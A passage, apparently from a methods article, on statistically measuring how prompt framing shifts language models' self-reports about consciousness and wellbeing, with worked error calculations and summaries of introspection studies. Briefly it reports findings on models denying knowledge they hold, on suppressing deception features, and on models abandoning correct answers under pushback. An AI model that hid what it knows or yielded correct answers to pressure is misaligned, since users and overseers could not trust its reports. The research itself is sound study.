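| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 83 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.11 |

Doubling the number of wordings without adding queries helps more than collecting ten times as many answers to the same ten wordings. Answers to ten wordings can never give more precision than 10/0.2, or 50, independent answers, however many the researcher collects. Messing derives the same result using a formula for the variance of an average, in which the part due to wording shrinks only as the number of wordings grows. An error margin based on repeats keeps narrowing as answers accumulate, but the error from wording does not shrink. In Messing's safety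 and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small.

The chi-square test has the same problem. If the framing had no effect but each condition used its own ten wordings, an ordinary chi-square test at the 5 percent level would give a false positive about half the time. A rough correction is to divide chi-square by 2.8. If the counts for A and B had come from such a design, this correction would lower their chi-square from 13.33 to 4.76 and raise the p-value from 0.01 to 0.31.

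### Resampling and shuffling whole wordings

The remedy is to treat the wording as the unit of analysis. For a confidence interval around a signed change, such as the rise in ratings of 2, a cluster bootstrap draws wordings with replacement and keeps all the answers to each one. These intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few clusters. Plisiecki and colleagues had only 11 clusters, the organisations behind their models, so they added a wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole clusters' deviations, and a sign test. The effect they tested went in the same direction in all 11 organisations, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if both directions were equally likely.

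A permutation test needs the same change. Whole wordings are exchangeable but individual answers from different wordings aren't, so the analyst should shuffle the framing labels between wordings and keep each wording's answers together. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a test of this kind to find which features of wording make models agree when they grade text. It shuffles the features among whole prompts 10,000 times, within the same experiment and family of models, so that the task and the graded items stay fixed. None of the six features tested consistently raised agreement.

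The number of wordings limits how small the p-value can be. With three wordings of each framing, there are 20 ways to assign the framing labels to the wordings. Swapping the two groups leaves TV unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four wordings of each framing, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

A researcher who rewords the question rather than the framing should use the same wordings under both framings. A wording that raises contentment ratings will then raise them in both conditions, so most of its effect cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about comparing models, where a grouping factor that every model shares adds little to the error in the difference between them. In the best case, where each wording has the same effect under both framings, the average TV produced by chance falls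 from 0.18 to about 0.10. The permutation test then swaps the two framing labels within each wording, and it needs at least six wordings to reach a p-value below 0.05.

Rewording the question doesn't replace rewording the framing. If all the answers under B come from the same system prompt, they form a single cluster with respect to that prompt, even if the question comes in 50 versions. The researcher can conclude that this system prompt affects answers to many versions of the question, but not that other prompts expressing the same idea would too.

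The same writer, human or model, should also produce the wordings for every framing, because differences between writers can otherwise look like differences between conditions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in the voices of 36 personas, and a third system decided on a remedy. Differences between the two sets of rewrites accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance within complaints, while the persona's overall effect accounted for 0.04 percent. If one model had written half the personas and the other model the rest, the models' writing styles could easily have passed for differences between personas.

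### Changes over time

Even an identical prompt may give a different distribution a month later. Huang and Lee reran their basic prompt one to two months after the main experiment. On vaccine safety, the W1 between the predictions and the real respondents' answers fell by 0.085 steps for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.044 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both changes remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

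These figures give only a minimum for the distance between the old and new runs. W1 obeys the triangle inequality, so if one run is 0.085 steps closer to the human answers than another, the two runs must be at least 0.085 steps apart. The runs may differ because the provider updated the model, but Huang and Lee can't rule out ordinary variation between runs, which their confidence intervals don't cover.

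Plisiecki and colleagues found more stability. Scores on their scales correlated at 0.93 over eight months, and they attribute almost none of the difference to drift. But a high correlation means only that the models kept their relative positions. The correlation would be the same if every model's score had risen by the same amount, and a researcher who tested one framing in spring and another in autumn could mistake such a rise for a framing effect.

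*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that drift looks like noise in data from a single period. A simple remedy is to put all the planned queries for both framings in one list, shuffle it and run them in that order, so that any change in the model affects both framings about equally. Data from earlier studies can't be shuffled in with new queries, so anyone who compares a new framing with an old baseline should collect the baseline again.

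### The order of the options

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports 167,400 simulated interviews. Each of nine models answered 62 questions from the World Values Survey in their original form and in 11 altered forms, 25 times per form. The alterations included typos, synonyms, paraphrases, a missing "don't know" option and a reversed list of answers.

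All nine models favoured the last option. Moving the first answer to the end of the list made the models choose it more often, by 5 percent in the least affected model and by about 2,000 percent in the most affected. Suppose a model gives an extra 10 percent of its answers to whichever rating comes last, and a researcher lists the ratings from 1 to 5 under one framing and from 5 to 1 under the other. The difference in order alone would create a TV of 0.10 and a W1 of 0.40 steps, the same W1 as between framings A and C. Both framings should therefore use the same orders in the same proportions, as in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's conformity experiment. For a rating scale, running half the queries in ascending order and half in descending order is usually enough.

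Rupprecht and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more robust. They counted how often an altered question produced exactly the same 25 answers as the original, in any order. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often did so on more than half the questions, while the smallest Llama model did so on fewer than 5 percent. But even with the question unchanged, a model that says "yes" half the time would match its own earlier counts only 11 percent of the time. The smaller models varied more between repeats, so some of their apparent sensitivity to wording must be chance. Studies of rewordings therefore have good reason to collect repeats too, since a second batch of answers to the original questions would have shown how much was chance.

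### When the coder makes mistakes

Free-text answers add the error of whoever, or whatever, sorts them into categories. Suppose that a coder mislabels 10 percent of the "yes" answers as "no" and 10 percent of the "no" answers as "yes". If the true share of "yes" is p, the coder reports

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A rise from 20 to 70 percent becomes a rise from 26 to 66 percent, so the TV drops from 0.50 to 0.40. Any shift between two answers shrinks by a fifth, because the constant 0.1 cancels out of the difference. In general, the TV shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates. A researcher who knows these rates, for example from checking a sample by hand, can correct the measured TV here by dividing it by 0.8. The correction doesn't restore the lost precision, so detecting the shift still takes roughly 50 percent more answers.

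That correction assumes that the coder's error rates are the same under both framings. If the true share of "yes" stays at 20 percent but the coder errs 10 percent of the time under one framing and 20 percent under the other, the reported shares are 26 and 32 percent, a 6-point shift caused entirely by coding errors.

Errors of this size are realistic. When Rupprecht and colleagues used language models to extract the chosen option from each reply, accuracy ranged from 77 to 97.5 percent, while a carefully written search pattern got every reply in their test sample right. The structure of the coding prompt can also affect the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, although replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. Studies usually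 code all their answers with one prompt, so collecting more answers can't average out that prompt's effect. To check whether the measured shift depends on the prompt, researchers can recode a sample of the answers with two or three other versions, without telling the coder which framing each answer came from.

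## What a shift, or its absence, says about the self-report

Suppose a model always answers "no" to "Are you conscious?", whatever the framing. Total variation (TV), the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Wasserstein distance (W1) between any two framings are then all zero, whether the "no" is true or is a false answer the model has learned to give regardless. The formulas use only the answer probabilities, which are the same in both cases. A change in the answers is just as ambiguous, because the new framing may have brought out a report the model was holding back or created one by suggestion. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the answer distributions.

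### When the answers stay the same

The best argument for trusting stable reports over unstable ones is that a report that depends on some lasting state of the model shouldn't also depend on whether the prompt asks for the reply in a code block. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, call stability under such changes a minimal but not sufficient condition for believing that reports track a model's welfare.

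Three Claude models and one open model, Hermes 3.1, answered a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire adapted from one for people. It covers topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and total scores range from 42 to 294. Each item was presented in a fresh conversation, and the full questionnaire was run 20 times with each version of the prompt. In the altered versions, the model had to use a code block, put a mathematical symbol after every sentence, put a flower emoji after every word or rate an unrelated dialogue, or it was told that it disliked cats. The total score changed significantly in 16 of the 19 comparisons with usable data. Claude Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 with the code block, or about 0.6 steps per item on the seven-point scale, while the standard deviation between runs of the same version was under 5.

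Within each version, though, the answers were fairly coherent, even though half the items are worded in reverse. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another. Even a model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to everything passes their coherence check, with a total of 168. The ordinary totals for Claude Sonnet 4 (170) and Hermes (161) are close to this neutral total. Neutral answers can't explain the total of 253 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached after the unrelated dialogue.

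These models failed the minimal condition, but passing it would not have shown that their reports were true, because training can also make answers stable. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, studied denials in 115 models and argues that developers train models to deny having experiences or preferences. DeTure concludes that we can't trust such models' reports about their intentions or safety either. Šekrst doesn't go that far, but agrees that a trained denial is no evidence about the experience it denies. Likewise, if a model were trained to say that it is suffering, its saying so would be no evidence about whether it is. A trained answer can still be correct, as when a model has learned to say that it is a language model.

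The two-process theory of Plisiecki and colleagues is the most developed version of this reading. In this theory, post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, gives the model a warm, absorbed way of describing itself (persona installation). It also suppresses first-person claims to experiences that seem unsafe, such as distress or loss of control (attribution gating). Across 67 models tested before and after post-training, agreement with the warm items rose in 62, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with the distress items changed by only 0.04 on average, but individual models moved by as much as 0.4 in either direction.

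One Qwen model illustrates gating. Its agreement with distress items about itself fell from 0.47 to 0.08, while the gap between these answers and those it gave on behalf of a typical person grew from about zero to 0.37. Its answers for a typical person must therefore have stayed near 0.45. The model could still produce the content but no longer applied it to itself. If self-reports are trained policies of this kind, we would expect them to be stable over eight months, so their stability is little evidence that they are accurate. However, only the base models had their output restricted to the numbers on the scale, so some of the before-and-after change may come from the format.

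### When the answers change

The best evidence that a framing can bring out a report the model otherwise holds back comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a pattern associated with a concept, such as death or programming, to the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the start of a conversation. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. Some versions of the prompt also included a document.

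| Document in the prompt | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Explanation of how a model could detect an injection | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Poetic text about attention | below 47% | 47% |

Adding the explanation produced a TV of 0.40 when there had been an injection and 0.006 when there hadn't. The model said "yes" more often, but almost only when that was the correct answer. A strong "yes" signal also appeared in the model's intermediate layers and faded in the last few, which fits the idea of a held-back report.

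With no injection, the poetic text raised "yes" answers from 0.2 to 47 percent, a TV of 0.47 made up entirely of false reports. This false shift is larger than the true one, and a researcher couldn't tell which was which from the answer distributions alone. The explanation also doesn't work on every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing.

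A shift is the strongest evidence of suggestion when the framing changes but the thing reported on does not. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gave four models a tool that did nothing for their task but had a description suggesting relief. All four then rated the task as less aversive, and the drop was larger than with a neutrally described tool. The ratings are therefore not a reliable guide to the task. But if the description changed something inside the model, the ratings before and after could both be accurate about the model.

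### Checking reports against the model's internals

Martorell and Bianchi compared models' self-ratings with scores from probes. A probe is a direction in a model's internal activity that separates, for example, text written in a happy voice from text written in a sad one. They tracked wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, across 100 conversations per model. They took one score from each probe for the model's last reply before the rating question, and another at the start of its answer.

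The ratings matched probe scores taken after the question much more closely than scores taken before it. In the combinations of model and state where ratings and scores were positively and significantly related, the probe explained 13.6 percent of the variation in ratings when read after the question and 2.0 percent when read before. The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far, so the shift is not specific to questions about feelings.

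The ratings have some connection to these internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity along a probe, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell. If the probes are right, a researcher who compared ratings early and late in a conversation would get the direction of the change wrong. But the probes may not be entirely right, because the later probe score comes from the point where the model is about to produce its number and may partly reflect that number.

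A model's internal activity can also be evidence about whether its denial is sincere. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models about their own sentience in many wordings, and the models mostly said no. The January version covered small models, and the July version goes up to 120 billion parameters. Kaiser and Enderby also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to predict which answer a model treats as true. When a Qwen model was told to answer "yes" to everything, it gave "yes" a probability close to 1 even for its own sentience, but the best classifier's probability for "yes" stayed below 0.25. The same classifier disagreed with the model when the model denied knowing things it very probably knew, such as how people build jailbreak prompts.

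These results suggest that the denials aren't lies, but a model can be sincere and wrong about itself. They also seem to conflict with those of Berg and colleagues, who got more claims of consciousness when they suppressed features related to deception. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the suppression may have changed what the model represents as true, rather than stopped it from lying.

Another kind of internal evidence concerns where a report comes from. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models on a decision task but not on self-reports, and some became able to accurately report the preferences they had learned. The internal components that mattered for decisions and those that mattered for reports were more alike in the accurate models than in the others. In principle, such a test could distinguish two models with identical answer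 distributions. So far it has worked in a controlled setting where the researchers knew the preferences, and reports of contentment would be much harder to test.

### Asking about something else

Most researchers who study self-reports can't look inside the model, but they can ask a control question under the same framings, such as "How content is the user right now?" in the contentment example. If framing B also moves 20 of 100 answers about the user from 3 to 2, its system prompt probably makes the model's ratings more negative in general. This is a realistic concern because Martorell and Bianchi found that models' ratings of themselves were related to their ratings of the user almost as strongly as to their ratings of "the assistant".

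The control question has to follow the same framing as the question about the self. Balani and Panda found that repeated answers about subjective experience varied more in meaning than answers about free will or mathematics, with average scores of 0.34, 0.19 and 0.11. But only the questions about experience followed a prompt telling the model to attend to its own processing, so the extra variation could come from the topic or from that prompt. Asking about free will after the same prompt would help to separate the two.

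Kaiser and Enderby did use the same questions with and without such a prompt. Each of their 51 general questions has one version about the model, one about language models in general and one about humans. Each version also has a negated form, such as "Is it true that you are not conscious?" The table gives the average probability of "yes" for Qwen3-32b.

| Subject | Plain form, before → after the prompt | Negated form, before → after the prompt |
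|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.68 → 0.31 |
| Language models in general | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.40 |
| Humans | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.13 → 0.20 |

In the plain form, the probability of "yes" rose by 0.26 for the model itself and by only 0.05 for language models in general, so most of the shift looks specific to the self. In the negated form, it fell by 0.37 for the model and 0.38 for language models in general, so none of the shift looks specific to the self. After the prompt, the model gave "yes" the same low probability whether it was asked if it was conscious or if it was not conscious. A settled belief would not produce that pattern, and the written reasoning after this prompt was often incoherent. Berg and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the preceding prompt. Their experiments show that the self-referential prompt matters, but not that its effect is limited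 to answers about the self.

A control question about another agent can also show that a stable report has little to do with the particular model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. The predictions were consistent when repeated, but even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.24. Predictions about capable AI agents in general correlated with it at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves at 0.35. Asking about "you" did lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by 0.15 in questions that described the situation without showing the items.

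### Choosing a control that can move

A control question is useless if its answer is so certain that no framing could shift it. Suppose a framing multiplies the odds of "yes" by four on every question. A question with 20 percent "yes" answers rises to 50 percent, but one with 95 percent rises only to 98.7 percent. The total variation is 0.30 for the first question and 0.04 for the second, so the shift looks specific to the first question even though the framing changed the odds by the same factor on both.

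This may be why different controls give such different results in studies of injected concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but shifts of up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, the shift on confusing questions was larger than the shift on the question about injection. Answers to absurd questions can also shift. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. The answer was always "no" in normal conditions, but injecting a concept raised the rate of "yes" to between 12 and 16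 percent at its peak.

The best control therefore has the same answer options as the self question and a similar answer distribution under the baseline framing. Its subject also matters, because safety training makes models less willing to attribute minds to animals and natural objects as well as to themselves, according to work Šekrst cites. If a framing weakens this habit, answers about a dog's mind and the model's own may shift together. The small difference between the two shifts would then show that the habit is broad, not that the framing made the model more agreeable.

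### The difference between two shifts

Suppose a framing raises the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 50 percent on a question about the model and from 30 to 58 percent on a control question. The total variation distances are 0.30 and 0.28. Nearly all of the large shift in the self-report also appears on the control, which leaves only 2 percentage points that could be specific to questions about the model.

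That difference is noisier than either shift because it contains the sampling error of both. With 100 answers to each question under each framing, the standard error is 6.4 points for the self shift, 6.7 for the control shift and 9.3 for the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to +20 points. Little of the self shift appears to be specific to the self, but the interval is wide enough that two thirds of it could be.

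Measuring a self-specific shift as precisely as a single shift takes about twice as many answers per condition, and four conditions instead of two, so about four times as many answers in total. An 80 percent chance of detecting a self-specific shift of 10 points here would require about 680 answers per condition, or 2,700 altogether. These figures treat the control question as fixed. Another control might have moved by 15 points or 40, so it is better to use several and include the variation between them in the error.

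Subtracting the signed changes is safer than subtracting the TVs. In the plain form of the Qwen questions, "yes" rose for the model and fell for humans, so the signed changes differ by 0.54. The TVs were 0.26 for the model and 0.28 for humans, and subtracting them would suggest that nothing was specific to the self. Subtracting TVs can also create a difference from noise alone. The noise floor rises with the number of options, so a self question and a control with different numbers of options would seem to differ even if the framing affected neither.

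A permutation test that shuffles the framing labels within each question tests whether both shifts are zero, not whether they are equal. An ordinary bootstrap interval works for the difference between two signed changes, as long as it resamples whole wordings, keeping each one's answers together, when several answers share a wording.
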